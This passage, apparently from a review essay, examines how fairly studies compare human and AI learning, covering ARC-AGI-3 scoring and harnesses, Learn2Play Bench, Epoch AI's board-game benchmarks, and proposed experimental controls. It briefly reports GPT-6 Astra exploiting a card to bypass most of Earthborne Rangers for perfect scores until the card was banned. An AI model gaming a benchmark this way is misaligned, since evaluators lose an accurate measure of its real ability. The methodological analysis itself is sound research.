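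Kühl and colleagues' results already contain a pair like this, if difficulty is measured by accuracy after the same number of examples. People found the rule about five black tiles easiest and the diagonal rule hardest, while the algorithms had the opposite ranking. This is similar to the double dissociation in the tile-revealing game, except that here the people and the algorithms received the same number of examples.

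An opposite ranking shows that the learners differ, but the difference may come from experience. Bier and colleagues illustrate this with puzzles in which people must find what distinguishes two sets of shapes. Over 95% of people could tell that one set contained triangles and the other circles, but only 36% noticed that the shapes in one set narrowed in the middle. Knowing words for the relevant concepts was strongly correlated with solving the puzzles easily.

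### A task designed to block prior knowledge

Another approach is to choose a task where prior knowledge helps little. *Model Human Learners* (MacLellan, 2025) compared people with simulated students, programs that learn by searching for a sequence of arithmetic operations that explains a correct answer. The programs were not trained on human data.

The main comparison used a puzzle with boxes, arrows and sums. In the easy problems, people calculated the sum in the top row and entered the result. In the hard ones, they had to discover that the missing number should make the lower sum equal the number an arrow pointed to. The designers deliberately made this rule hard to spot, and few people solved the first hard problem. In one condition, only the correct procedure gave a whole number, while in the other, incorrect procedures could also give one.

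| Correct answers on hard problems | People | Simulated students |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct procedure gives a whole number | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Incorrect procedures can also give whole numbers | 8.8% | 10.0% |

MacLellan concludes that the people and the programs started with the same relevant knowledge. The low scores support this but do not prove it. People already knew arithmetic, and the programs had it built in. The 202 participants were online workers, so some of their mistakes may also have come from inattention. The stronger evidence is that both groups did about twice as well when only the correct procedure gave a whole number.

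Earlier researchers had suggested that the first condition was easier because whole numbers are easier to calculate with. The programs calculate with fractions just as easily, yet they showed the same effect. The effect therefore does not require difficulty with fractions, although such difficulty could still contribute to it in people. MacLellan suggests instead that fewer incorrect procedures fit the answer in the first condition. For example, a learner might explain an answer of 4 as 7 − 3, 2 + 2 or 2 × 2.

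In MacLellan's other experiment, on adding and multiplying fractions, prior knowledge helped the students, who got 53.8% of their first problems wrong, while the simulated students got all of theirs wrong. Despite these very different starting points, the order of the problems affected both groups similarly. In each group, learners who practised mixed problem types made more mistakes during practice than those who practised one type at a time, but did better on the final test.

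### What equal training leaves unequal

People and machines may not get the same use out of the same examples. Van Dyck and Gruber's participants saw each training photograph once and had to remember it, while the networks could go through the photographs repeatedly until their error on a separate set stopped falling. Kühl and colleagues kept the examples on the screen, which makes memory less important. But people may still overlook an example that an algorithm processes every time, and unlike an algorithm, they get tired.

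The amount of training can also differ greatly, even when the mixture of examples is similar. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave people 120 to 150 training trials but trained each transformer for 5,000 steps of 128 examples, or 640,000 examples in total. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* describes a later version of the tree task in which a network had 20,000 training images, 50 times the number of trials in the original human experiment.

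Giving people as much training as the transformers received would be expensive. At five seconds per trial, 640,000 trials would take one person about 890 hours, or 22 working weeks. The participants earned about £10 an hour, so training the 120 people in the first experiment would cost over £1 million. Over those months, they could also forget, lose interest or think about the task outside the laboratory.

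Reducing the transformers' training to 150 examples would take little compute, but they would learn too little for a useful comparison. Their weights were updated once per 128 examples, so they would get only one full update. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield instead tested learners that had mostly mastered the training task. That is a reasonable way to study which strategy people and transformers adopt, but it cannot show which of them learns faster.

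## Testing people and models on problems new to both

People and machines rarely benefit equally from the same training, so some researchers skip the training and test both on problems that neither has seen before. This rules out practice on the problems themselves, but related practice still helps, as it did for the biologist who had studied a thousand other insect species.

### Hidden tasks in a known arena

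*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 artificial agents in a simulated 3D arena. The player collects coloured balls, called fruit, while the available points decrease over time. Green and yellow fruit earn points, red fruit ends the round, and walls, ramps and boxes may be in the way. The tasks imitate tests that psychologists give to animals, such as getting through a maze or finding food that has rolled out of sight behind a screen.

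The agents came from a 2019 competition. Their developers had the arena and every type of object in it, and knew that the agents would face problems animals can solve, but the organisers kept the 300 test tasks secret. Voudouris and colleagues used 40 of these tasks, four from each of ten levels. The children watched a two-minute video explaining the rules and could repeat some tutorial rounds as often as they wished. They had twice as long as the agents for each task, because they might react more slowly or see the screen less clearly.

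On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%. The table shows how likely a randomly chosen agent was to outscore a randomly chosen child, with a tie counted as half.

| Level | What the tasks require | Chance that the agent does better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaching food in the open | 35% |
| 2 | Choosing the better of several visible foods | 43% |
| 3 | Getting round obstacles | 3% |
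| 4 | Avoiding harmful zones | 17% |
| 5 | Working out where food must be | 13% |
| 6 | Earlier kinds of task in new colours | 10% |
| 7 | Earlier kinds of task with the view cut off at intervals | 19% |
| 8 | Remembering food that has gone out of sight | 5% |
| 9 | Comparing numbers of foods | 14% |
| 10 | Using objects to get at food | 25% |

The differences on the first two levels were not statistically significant. Both groups did badly on level 10. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, which guards against "anthropofabulation", the habit of exaggerating what people can do.

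Level 6 gives the clearest evidence about what the agents had learned. One of its tasks was simply to reach a piece of fruit, much like a task on level 1 except for the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling. The agents did far worse on the recoloured version. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on shortcuts, surface features that happened to correlate with success in training.

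The agents and the children were familiar with different things. The agents had trained in the same arena with the same objects, for an unknown number of rounds because the developers did not disclose their methods. Some agents also had help from developers who could guess what the tests would involve. The winner of the competition, for example, had earned rewards in training for moving upwards, which made it seek out ramps. The children's only experience of the arena was the tutorial, but they had spent years among walls, slopes and objects that roll under furniture.

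Many children also knew similar spaces from video games. Their results fell into two loose clusters, and children who often played with a joystick were more likely to be in one of them. Some of the variation among the children therefore probably reflects practice at moving through simulated spaces rather than reasoning about hidden food. Age made no clear difference, although there were only 7 to 16 children of each age. The published averages by age also look unreliable, since six- and eight-year-olds have identical figures to four decimal places, as do seven- and ten-year-olds.

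The rule for excluding participants favoured the agents. Voudouris and colleagues removed anyone who failed two of the four easiest tasks, to screen out broken software and agents that could not walk to food. This removed 24 of the 54 agents with complete results but only 7 of the 59 children. The children's lead is therefore solid evidence that these agents, built seven years ago, could not carry their training over to new arrangements of familiar objects, but it does not show that a child with no experience of the world would have done better.

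### Games without instructions

Each game in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has its own rules, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it has 135 games, 25 public and 110 private. All are played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens until the player acts.

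The designers tried to make prior knowledge less useful. They relied only on core knowledge, as Chollet had proposed in 2019, and left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed by looking for a single program that could solve two of them. If that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

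The human players were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco. The foundation paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Each person had one attempt at each game, lasting at most 30 minutes. They could restart a level but not return to one they had finished. These controls matter because an earlier preview had collected data online, and ARC Prize acknowledged that people there might have played anonymously before logging in for their supposed first attempt.

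The report counts 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts 458. Both describe the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people independently completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried. On the public games, only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded.

The foundation also discarded or revised games that too few people could complete, so the 100% figure is a condition for inclusion rather than a finding. The condition is fairly easy to meet. Even if only one person in five can complete a game, a panel of ten has a 62% chance of including at least two who can.

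### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

level score = (human baseline / model's actions)²

A model that completes a level in the baseline number of actions scores 100% for it. One that needs twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and a cap of 115% per level keeps one lucky level from dominating the total. Each level's weight is its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. In a game with five levels, a model that completes them all with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

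The baseline was originally the second-best player's result on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median result among players who completed the level, partly because one lucky early choice could give a player an unbeatable result. Suppose ten people try a level and four complete it, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle results, so the baseline is 40. Under the old rule it would have been 30. A model that needs 60 actions now scores 44% instead of 25%, and the six people who failed don't affect either score.

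Most people would therefore score well below 100% on the scale used for models. On a public game called ft09, four of the ten players completed all six levels. The other six completed three, two, two, one, none and none. Even if every player had matched the baseline on each level they finished, the ten would have averaged at most 46%.

When the benchmark came out, the best models scored below 1%, and the foundation compared this with the 100% for humans. The Decoder warned at the time that people and machines were not scored on the same scale. The gap was large on any reasonable measure, but comparing the two scores exaggerated it.

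### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The gap has since closed. The table combines the launch score from the technical report with later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
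| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Smaller models still do poorly. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81%.

The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information it can retain. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the same private games. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With the other, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%, so the 99.95% in the table presumably comes from that harness too. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

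The second harness seems fairer for a comparison with people. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago without writing it down, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move has a handicap no participant had. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own programs, such as a maze solver it built for one game. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, since the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

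With the second harness and the most reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models learned to complete the games. The result is strong evidence that a model can now learn such games with less trial and error than a typical successful person.

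However, the number of actions is only one measure of efficiency. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, the scoring ignores internal computation, so a model can think for any length of time before each move, whereas people had about 20 minutes for a whole game. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize puts a human attempt at about $13 before bonuses. Measured by money, people are still more efficient, though model prices may fall.

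People also saw the games as coloured pictures, while models received them as grids of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception of the grids, not planning, determines results on the benchmark. The foundation's technical report disagrees that perception is the limit. It describes a variant of one game on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built, even though the format was the same. A model can therefore succeed with this format, but the format may still put it at a disadvantage.

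### Comparing models with the best players

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well players handle a game the first time they play it. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed the 20 text-based games in *Learn2Play Bench* to test whether players improve over repeated attempts. Players know the goal and the available actions, but the rules are hidden and are unfamiliar or defy common sense. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard does not help. Players get five rounds of most games and ten rounds of the five hardest. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between rounds, but the rules stay the same.

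Strange rules make it less likely that a model can succeed by recalling something from its pretraining. Li and colleagues also checked this by removing a model's memory of earlier rounds. When Claude Opus 5 could reread those rounds, its score rose by an average of 11.4 points (out of 100) from the early rounds to the late ones. When it started every round afresh, its score fell by 5.1 points. The improvement therefore came from experience with the game, although pretraining may still have helped by teaching the model how to investigate hidden rules in general.

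People played the same games as the agents. Li and colleagues report that the top players had higher peak performance than any agent, tried more varied sequences of actions and recovered more often after setbacks. But the results for the two strongest models and three groups of top players are closer than this suggests.

| Player | Peak score | Average over all rounds | Gain from early to late rounds |
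|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Best three people | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 |
| Best five people | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |

Only the best person had a higher peak than Opus 5.5. Both models beat all three human groups on their average over all rounds and their gain from early to late rounds. However, Li and colleagues also fitted a straight line through all the rounds, and by that measure the best person improved faster than Opus 5.5, at 7.3 points a round compared with 5.2.

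Choosing people by their peak scores and then comparing those scores with a model's gives the human side a further advantage. Suppose 25 people are equally good at a game, and their peak scores vary by luck, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12. The best of them will score about 84 on average. With 100 people, the best will score about 90, although nobody is any better at the game. If the winners played a new game of the same kind, they would score around 60.

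Real players also differ in skill, so the best ones in this study were probably better than average as well as luckier. But a model's peak score is the average of three separate trials, not the best of them. The model side involved some selection too, because Opus 5.5 had the highest peak of the eleven models tested. The best person is the right choice for testing whether anyone can still beat every model. But top players' scores are weak evidence of how a typical person learns, as the Atari tester's scores were.

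### Ten rounds of a board game

Researchers can also get an unfamiliar task by picking an obscure game instead of inventing one. For its benchmark EBR-bench, the research group Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The benchmark covers the first five days of the story, which contain 21 objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours to play. Models receive the rulebook and can take notes. They are told that only their last playthroughs count, so they can use the earlier ones to explore.

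Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported at the launch that models did not improve, even over 30 playthroughs. Their main weakness was tactical. Damage, which the game calls fatigue, uses up a player's cards and so shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and a player choosing moves at random takes 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1. The models also kept choosing similar starting cards, although the choice of cards can double the highest possible score. Advice from an experienced player gained them only 2 to 3.5 extra objectives.

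The human standard at that point was 20 objectives, based on what one experienced player remembered of a recent game. Epoch AI guessed that beginners would get between 0 and 8 on their first attempt. A single expert can show that a high score is possible, but a model's failure to reach it after 30 playthroughs is only weak evidence that people would improve faster.

Epoch AI then ran a proper study, described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. In July and August it recruited 15 people from its staff's personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out early. Participants could play ten times using the same game engine as the models, and each person's score was the better of their last two games. One person achieved all 21 objectives. Some participants already knew the game, so the group's average is not a beginner's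 average.

Models have since started to learn from practice. To measure this, Epoch AI compares a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it gets only two and has to score immediately. As of October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the longer run in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. People cannot start again as beginners, so Epoch AI subtracts the best of their first two games from the best of their last two. This could overstate how much people learn, because their first games did not count, which gave them less reason to chase objectives. However, Epoch AI read the records of those games and saw no sign that anyone treated them as throwaway.

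GPT-6 Astra also found a card that let it bypass much of the game. According to Epoch AI, the model got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting this card. Epoch AI then banned the card, so newer models play without it. The published human scores come from games in which people could use it, and the best human player did. The comparison now slightly favours people, or at least the best player.

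Slay the Spire, another card game that Epoch AI uses, is much better known. Some months ago leading models could barely beat it, and now they win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Pretraining text may well include strategy guides for the game, so a model can win partly by remembering other players' strategies. A person who has read the same guides has the same kind of advantage, but researchers can ask people what they have read, and they usually can't find out what a model has read. Earthborne Rangers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because it is also a published game.

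### Related experience on both sides

Even games designed from scratch can remind players of things they already know. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They analysed 144 successful games by 64 people and 119 successful runs by language models. In 26% of the human games, the player compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. One player thought an object was a pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea. Models made such comparisons in 22% of their runs, likening one game to peg solitaire and another to the puzzle Lights Out.

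Liu and colleagues also looked for rules that players understood before seeing them in action. People did this for 4% of the rules, for example by guessing that a green square was the goal before they reached it, and the models did it for 7% to 11%. These percentages depend on what each player put into words, and people talking into a microphone leave out more than models that write notes. The study also covers only successful games, so it cannot show whether the comparisons helped. But it shows that both people and models approach these games with expectations from elsewhere, although the designers tried to avoid similarities with existing games.

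People and models need not come to the test with equal or even similar experience. A model may have read about thousands of games without playing any, and a human participant may have neither read about games nor played them. The foundation did not select people for puzzle experience, which makes its sample more representative but leaves each person's prior experience unknown.

Models can also practise on tasks made to resemble the test. The technical report explains how this could have happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static puzzles instead of games. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a program verifies, and train on them, repeating the process millions of times. Each test puzzle would still be new to the model, but it would resemble many that the model had practised.

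The foundation has some evidence that this kind of material reached at least one model. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use the same colours for these numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. The model's training data evidently included a lot of ARC data, though the remark doesn't show whether this was deliberate.

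For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore published only a small share of the games and made the private ones harder and different in kind. Early tests suggest this was necessary, because a high score on a familiar game did not carry over to an unfamiliar one. Researchers built harnesses with three public games in mind, and one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on the game variant mentioned above. On an unfamiliar game, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness.

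The top scores since September come from private games, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain them. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out, because outsiders do not know what the companies trained their models on. The foundation says its official scores are for systems not specially prepared for the benchmark, but it can enforce this more easily for harnesses than for training data.

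A benchmark also stops being new to models sooner than it does to people. The foundation can always recruit people who have never heard of the benchmark, and each of them sees a game only once. Model developers have known the format since a preview competition in July 2025. The people who set the baseline had no time to prepare, while developers had 16 months before GPT-6.2 scored 100%, whether or not they used that time.

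## Test procedure and the controls each claim needs

Even when a person and a model get the same unfamiliar problem, the way researchers run the test can favour one of them. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on which harness it used.

### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance partly to explain why fluent speakers make mistakes. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply the same distinction when a machine fails at something people find easy.

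Developmental psychologists already design tests around babies' physical limits. Babies who drop their toys may know that things fall but have poor control of their hands. In puppet shows that required no hand movements, babies looked longer at an object that floated without support than at one resting on a surface. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may lack the right vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

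Firestone proposes making a test fairer by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each learner.

Human limits help explain why changes too small for people to see can make a network mislabel a picture. People view pictures on screens, through eyes that lose fine detail. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) therefore put a model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that still fooled them. To make these networks label a cat as a dog, the changes had to add dog-like features. People who saw the changed picture briefly also took it for a dog.

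Networks also label some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe bars and swirls, but a network trained on ImageNet has to choose one of its fixed labels. In Zhou and Firestone (2019), people given a short list of these labels picked the network's answer more often than chance.

Adapting the task can mean using different material for each learner. Psychologists who study rewards give rats water and adults money, because money means nothing to a rat. A similar problem affected research on how much of a picture a viewer needs to recognise an object.

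### The recognition gap

Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. A single small step often made a large difference, which they called the recognition gap:

recognition gap = accuracy on the smallest recognisable crop − accuracy on the largest unrecognisable crop

If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise the next, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for machine-vision programs on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the programs lacked.

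But the original study had chosen its crops by testing people. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a network, keeping the crop it recognised best at each step until its probability for the correct object fell below one half. On these crops, the network's recognition gap was 0.99. Another study had already found that people have only a small gap on crops chosen with a network. People and networks can therefore both suddenly stop recognising an object, but at different crops.

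The result refutes the claim that only people show a sudden drop, but the figure of 0.99 does not show that the network's drop is sharper than a person's. The human figure is the share of people who named the object, and this average falls more gradually if different people fail at different crops. The network's figure is the probability that one network assigned to the correct answer, which can fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 if the network is overconfident.

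Firestone's three adjustments can make the testing conditions fairer, but a difference in training may remain. Firestone applied all three to the finding that networks struggled to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. None explained the failure, so Firestone inferred that it reflected a deep difference between people and those networks. But the dispute over the SVRT puzzles showed that feed-forward networks can learn sameness with pretraining or a different learning procedure.

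### Difficulties that hide what a learner knows

A test can also underestimate a learner because of difficulties unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists call these difficulties *task demands*. A child may know the answer to a question but misunderstand its wording or forget part of the story it refers to.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They gave each test in a more demanding and a less demanding form. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the more demanding form, the model had to write the coat's price. In the other, it only had to give the correct answer, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting answer, $3. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences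 was better or compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences.

The less demanding form usually produced better results, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models. This interaction between size and test form was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, all but the kind of puzzle with the chair and the coat. Hu and Frank also tested one model on two of the abilities at ten points during its training, and found that the demanding form underestimated its abilities more early in training than later.

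The same test format can therefore lower a less trained learner's score more. Suppose a beginner and an expert each know the answers to 80% of the questions. The expert has no trouble with the answer format and scores 80%, while the beginner gets a quarter of those questions wrong because of the format and scores 60%. A researcher could mistake the 20-point difference for a difference in knowledge. Hu and Frank studied only models, so they do not show how large this effect is for people new to a task.

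Practice trials reduce the problem for people, but they are also training. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) describes an attempt to avoid them by giving each person only one test question and asking any qualification questions afterwards. Models trained to follow instructions did worse than people under these conditions, but largely matched them when given a few examples. The paper calls the human condition perhaps contrived, because most experiments let people get used to the task. Whether practice trials make a comparison fairer depends on whether researchers want to measure how people handle a new instruction or what they can do once they understand it.

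### Exaggerating what people can do

Buckner (2021) warns in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that *anthropofabulation*, the habit of exaggerating human ability, can make comparisons with other minds unfair. For example, comparative psychologists have tested children sitting on the lap of someone they knew, but chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers. Researchers may overlook this difference if they assume that human reasoning doesn't depend on such comforts.

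Buckner argues that a similar bias makes people appear to learn from fewer examples than they do. We might count a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as one example, even though the baby sees the toy from many angles. At 10 to 12 images a second, the minimum rate for seeing continuous motion, the baby would see 6,000 to 7,200 images in that time. The brain may then replay the experience during sleep, so Buckner suggests that the ten minutes might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples.

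The same argument applies to learning a new handwritten character from a single example. Adults can do this only after years of reading and writing other characters. Buckner concludes that critics cannot fairly fault a network for its extensive training until they know how many examples people needed to develop this ability.

This is a strong objection to treating adults' rapid learning as if it started from nothing, but it does not show that people and networks need similar amounts of practice. By Buckner's own figures, the Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. Lee would have had to replay every game 2,000 times in his head to match that total, and replaying old games provides less variety than playing new ones.

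Researchers can avoid exaggerating human scores by measuring them. Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and other people's beliefs. On average, people chose the one answer marked as correct only 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 45% on recognising supportive language, where guessing would give 50%, to 88% on simple ethical questions.

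Much of this disagreement may come from the benchmarks. One benchmark labelled a remark "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 on a scale where 100 meant "definitely supportive". A model that always gave the official answer would score 100% but often respond differently from people. Comparing the model's score with an assumed human score of 100% would hide this difference.

### What published standards cover

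Many benchmark developers publish too little about their human scores for anyone to judge how fair the comparison was. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Only 49 had a *human baseline*, meaning results from people to compare with the models' results. One of the 49 stated a time limit for the people, and one stated their screen resolution.

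Reporting standards are meant to fix this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's test. Wei and colleagues published a checklist for reporting human baselines in the same year. Better reporting can reveal an inequality, but researchers still have to remove it or allow for it.

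Funke and colleagues' checklist for designing experiments recommends isolating the property under study, aligning test conditions, distinguishing necessary mechanisms from merely sufficient ones, testing whether results generalise, and resisting human bias. One of their experiments shows why generalisation matters. People and a network had to decide whether an image contained a closed outline. People were right 88% of the time, and the network, after training on such images, was right 99.95% of the time.

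The network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or width of the lines, while people scored 91% with white lines instead of black. A second network that could process only small patches of the image reached nearly 90% on the original test, apparently by detecting loose ends on short lines. A high score on that test therefore doesn't show that a network has learned what a closed outline is, because it could do well without following an outline all the way round.

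Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, propose that researchers should allow for differences between human and machine cognition, match the trials, and follow good practice in psychology, such as running pilot studies and recruiting enough people. They demonstrate these three principles with an experiment on *one-shot learning* (learning a category from one example).

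The 134 participants studied invented, computer-generated objects so that they could not rely on prior knowledge. They saw five examples from each of five classes and one example from a new class. The classes had letters instead of meaningful names. Participants then classified six more objects, with blurred reminders on the screen so that the test would depend less on memory. The comparison program used a network pretrained on photographs. It stored the same kind of examples and labelled each new object based on the most similar stored examples.

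| Objects | Examples of the class | People correct | Program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Five | 94.6% | 92.7% |
| Easy | One | 95.8% | 54.4% |
| Hard | Five | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| Hard | One | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The program beat people on hard objects when it had five examples, but did much worse than people when it had one. Cowley and colleagues attribute the low score to the program's poor handling of unequal numbers of examples. If it takes a vote among the most similar stored examples, a class with five examples can contribute several votes and the new class only one. The program may then have chosen the wrong class even though the network represented the new object well. Comparing each object with the average of each class might have given a different result, so the low score is weak evidence about what the network had learned.

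Using invented objects reduced the difference in prior experience but did not remove it, because people had spent their lives telling objects apart and the network had trained on photographs. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that such measures cannot make people and algorithms equivalent.

The main proposals differ in how they treat unequal training:

| Proposal | Procedure | Unequal training |
|---|---|---|
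| Firestone | Equalise limits or adapt the task | Not one of the three adjustments, though one example concerns training |
| Funke and colleagues | Align conditions, test whether results generalise | Addressed directly: people's lifelong experience can make a test with little training data unfair |
| Cowley and colleagues | Match trials, follow good practice in psychology | Addressed in part: limit the role of past experience and report expertise |
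| Ying and colleagues | Collect human answers, measure their spread and uncertainty, and base realistic tasks on theory | Only where a model's training data may include the test questions |

None of these four lists includes, as a standard control, learning curves for both humans and artificial learners, or trained and untrained groups of each. Researchers could follow all four lists and still not know why a practised agent and an unpractised person perform differently.

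### Controls for four kinds of claim

The controls that researchers need depend on what they want to claim:

| Claim | Minimum controls |
|---|---|
| One learner performs better | The same problems and scoring; matched instructions and a response format both can use; a clearly defined group of people; a report of each side's training |
| One learner learns faster | All of the above; learning curves for both, in the same unit of practice; several target scores; a full account of prior experience and tuning |
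| Both have the same inductive bias | Matched instructions; trained and untrained groups on each side; cross-testing between distributions; an ideal-player score; a comparison of individual answers; an account of prior experience |
| The bias has the same origin | Everything needed to show the same bias; evidence of how it develops in people; agents trained with and without its proposed cause |

A claim about higher performance doesn't require equal training, but researchers have to say which people they tested. For example, a comparison with novices doesn't show that a model outperforms experts.

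For a claim about faster learning, researchers should report an agent's practice both with and without the hyperparameter search. If a developer trains an agent on 1,000 boards for each of 50 combinations of hyperparameters, and trains the final agent on another 1,000, the total is 51,000 boards with the search and 1,000 without it.

A claim that people and artificial agents have shared or different biases needs trained and untrained groups of each, because otherwise training and type of learner vary together. Suppose untrained people score 20 points higher on rule boards than on controls, while trained agents score 10 points lower. If trained people also score 10 points lower, practice is enough to explain the difference, but if they still score 20 points higher, practice doesn't explain it. An agent with random weights can do almost nothing, so a pretrained model is often a better counterpart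 to untrained people.

*Cross-testing* means testing learners on both the distribution they trained on and the other one. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether a group learned its own boards well or would have done equally well on any boards. As the outlines showed, a learner can score highly on familiar material by using a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

An *ideal-player score* shows how much of a difference in scores comes from the tasks themselves. In the 3 by 3 version of the tile game, an ideal player uncovers 0.5 blue tiles on rule boards and 1.33 on null boards. Someone who averages 1.0 and 1.5 uncovers 0.5 more than the ideal player on rule boards, but only 0.17 more on null boards. The raw scores alone would make this person appear particularly good at using the rule, because they uncover fewer blue tiles on rule boards than on null boards.

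Researchers also need to check whether the tasks differ in other ways. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on Melanie Mitchell's keynote at NeurIPS 2025, describes a 2007 study in which babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only in the helping scenes. When they added bouncing to the pushing scenes, the preference disappeared. The original study's first author disputed their version of the experiment, but a 2024 replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

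Learners can reach the same correct answer using different rules. The essay also reports a study in which people and three reasoning models solved simple grid puzzles and stated the rule they had used. When their answers were correct, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. In the remaining cases, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples by accident. Comparing answers on new grids where these rules give different results would provide stronger evidence, because a learner's description of its reasoning may be inaccurate.

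Showing that people and agents acquired a bias in the same way is harder still, because training an agent shows only one way to acquire it. Researchers can study how people acquired it by comparing children of different ages, or people with more or less of the relevant experience, but they can seldom control a child's experience as they control an agent's training.

### A redesigned tile-revealing experiment

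The following design illustrates how researchers could combine these controls. Nobody has run it, and its group sizes, amounts of practice and times are assumptions.

Each board is a 4 by 4 grid with eight red tiles, one of which is visible at the start. On rule boards, every row has exactly two red tiles. There are 1,296 such boards. On cluster boards, red tiles tend to be adjacent, but the two-per-row rule does not hold. There are only 12,870 ways to place eight red tiles, so researchers can list them all and create the control boards without a neural network.

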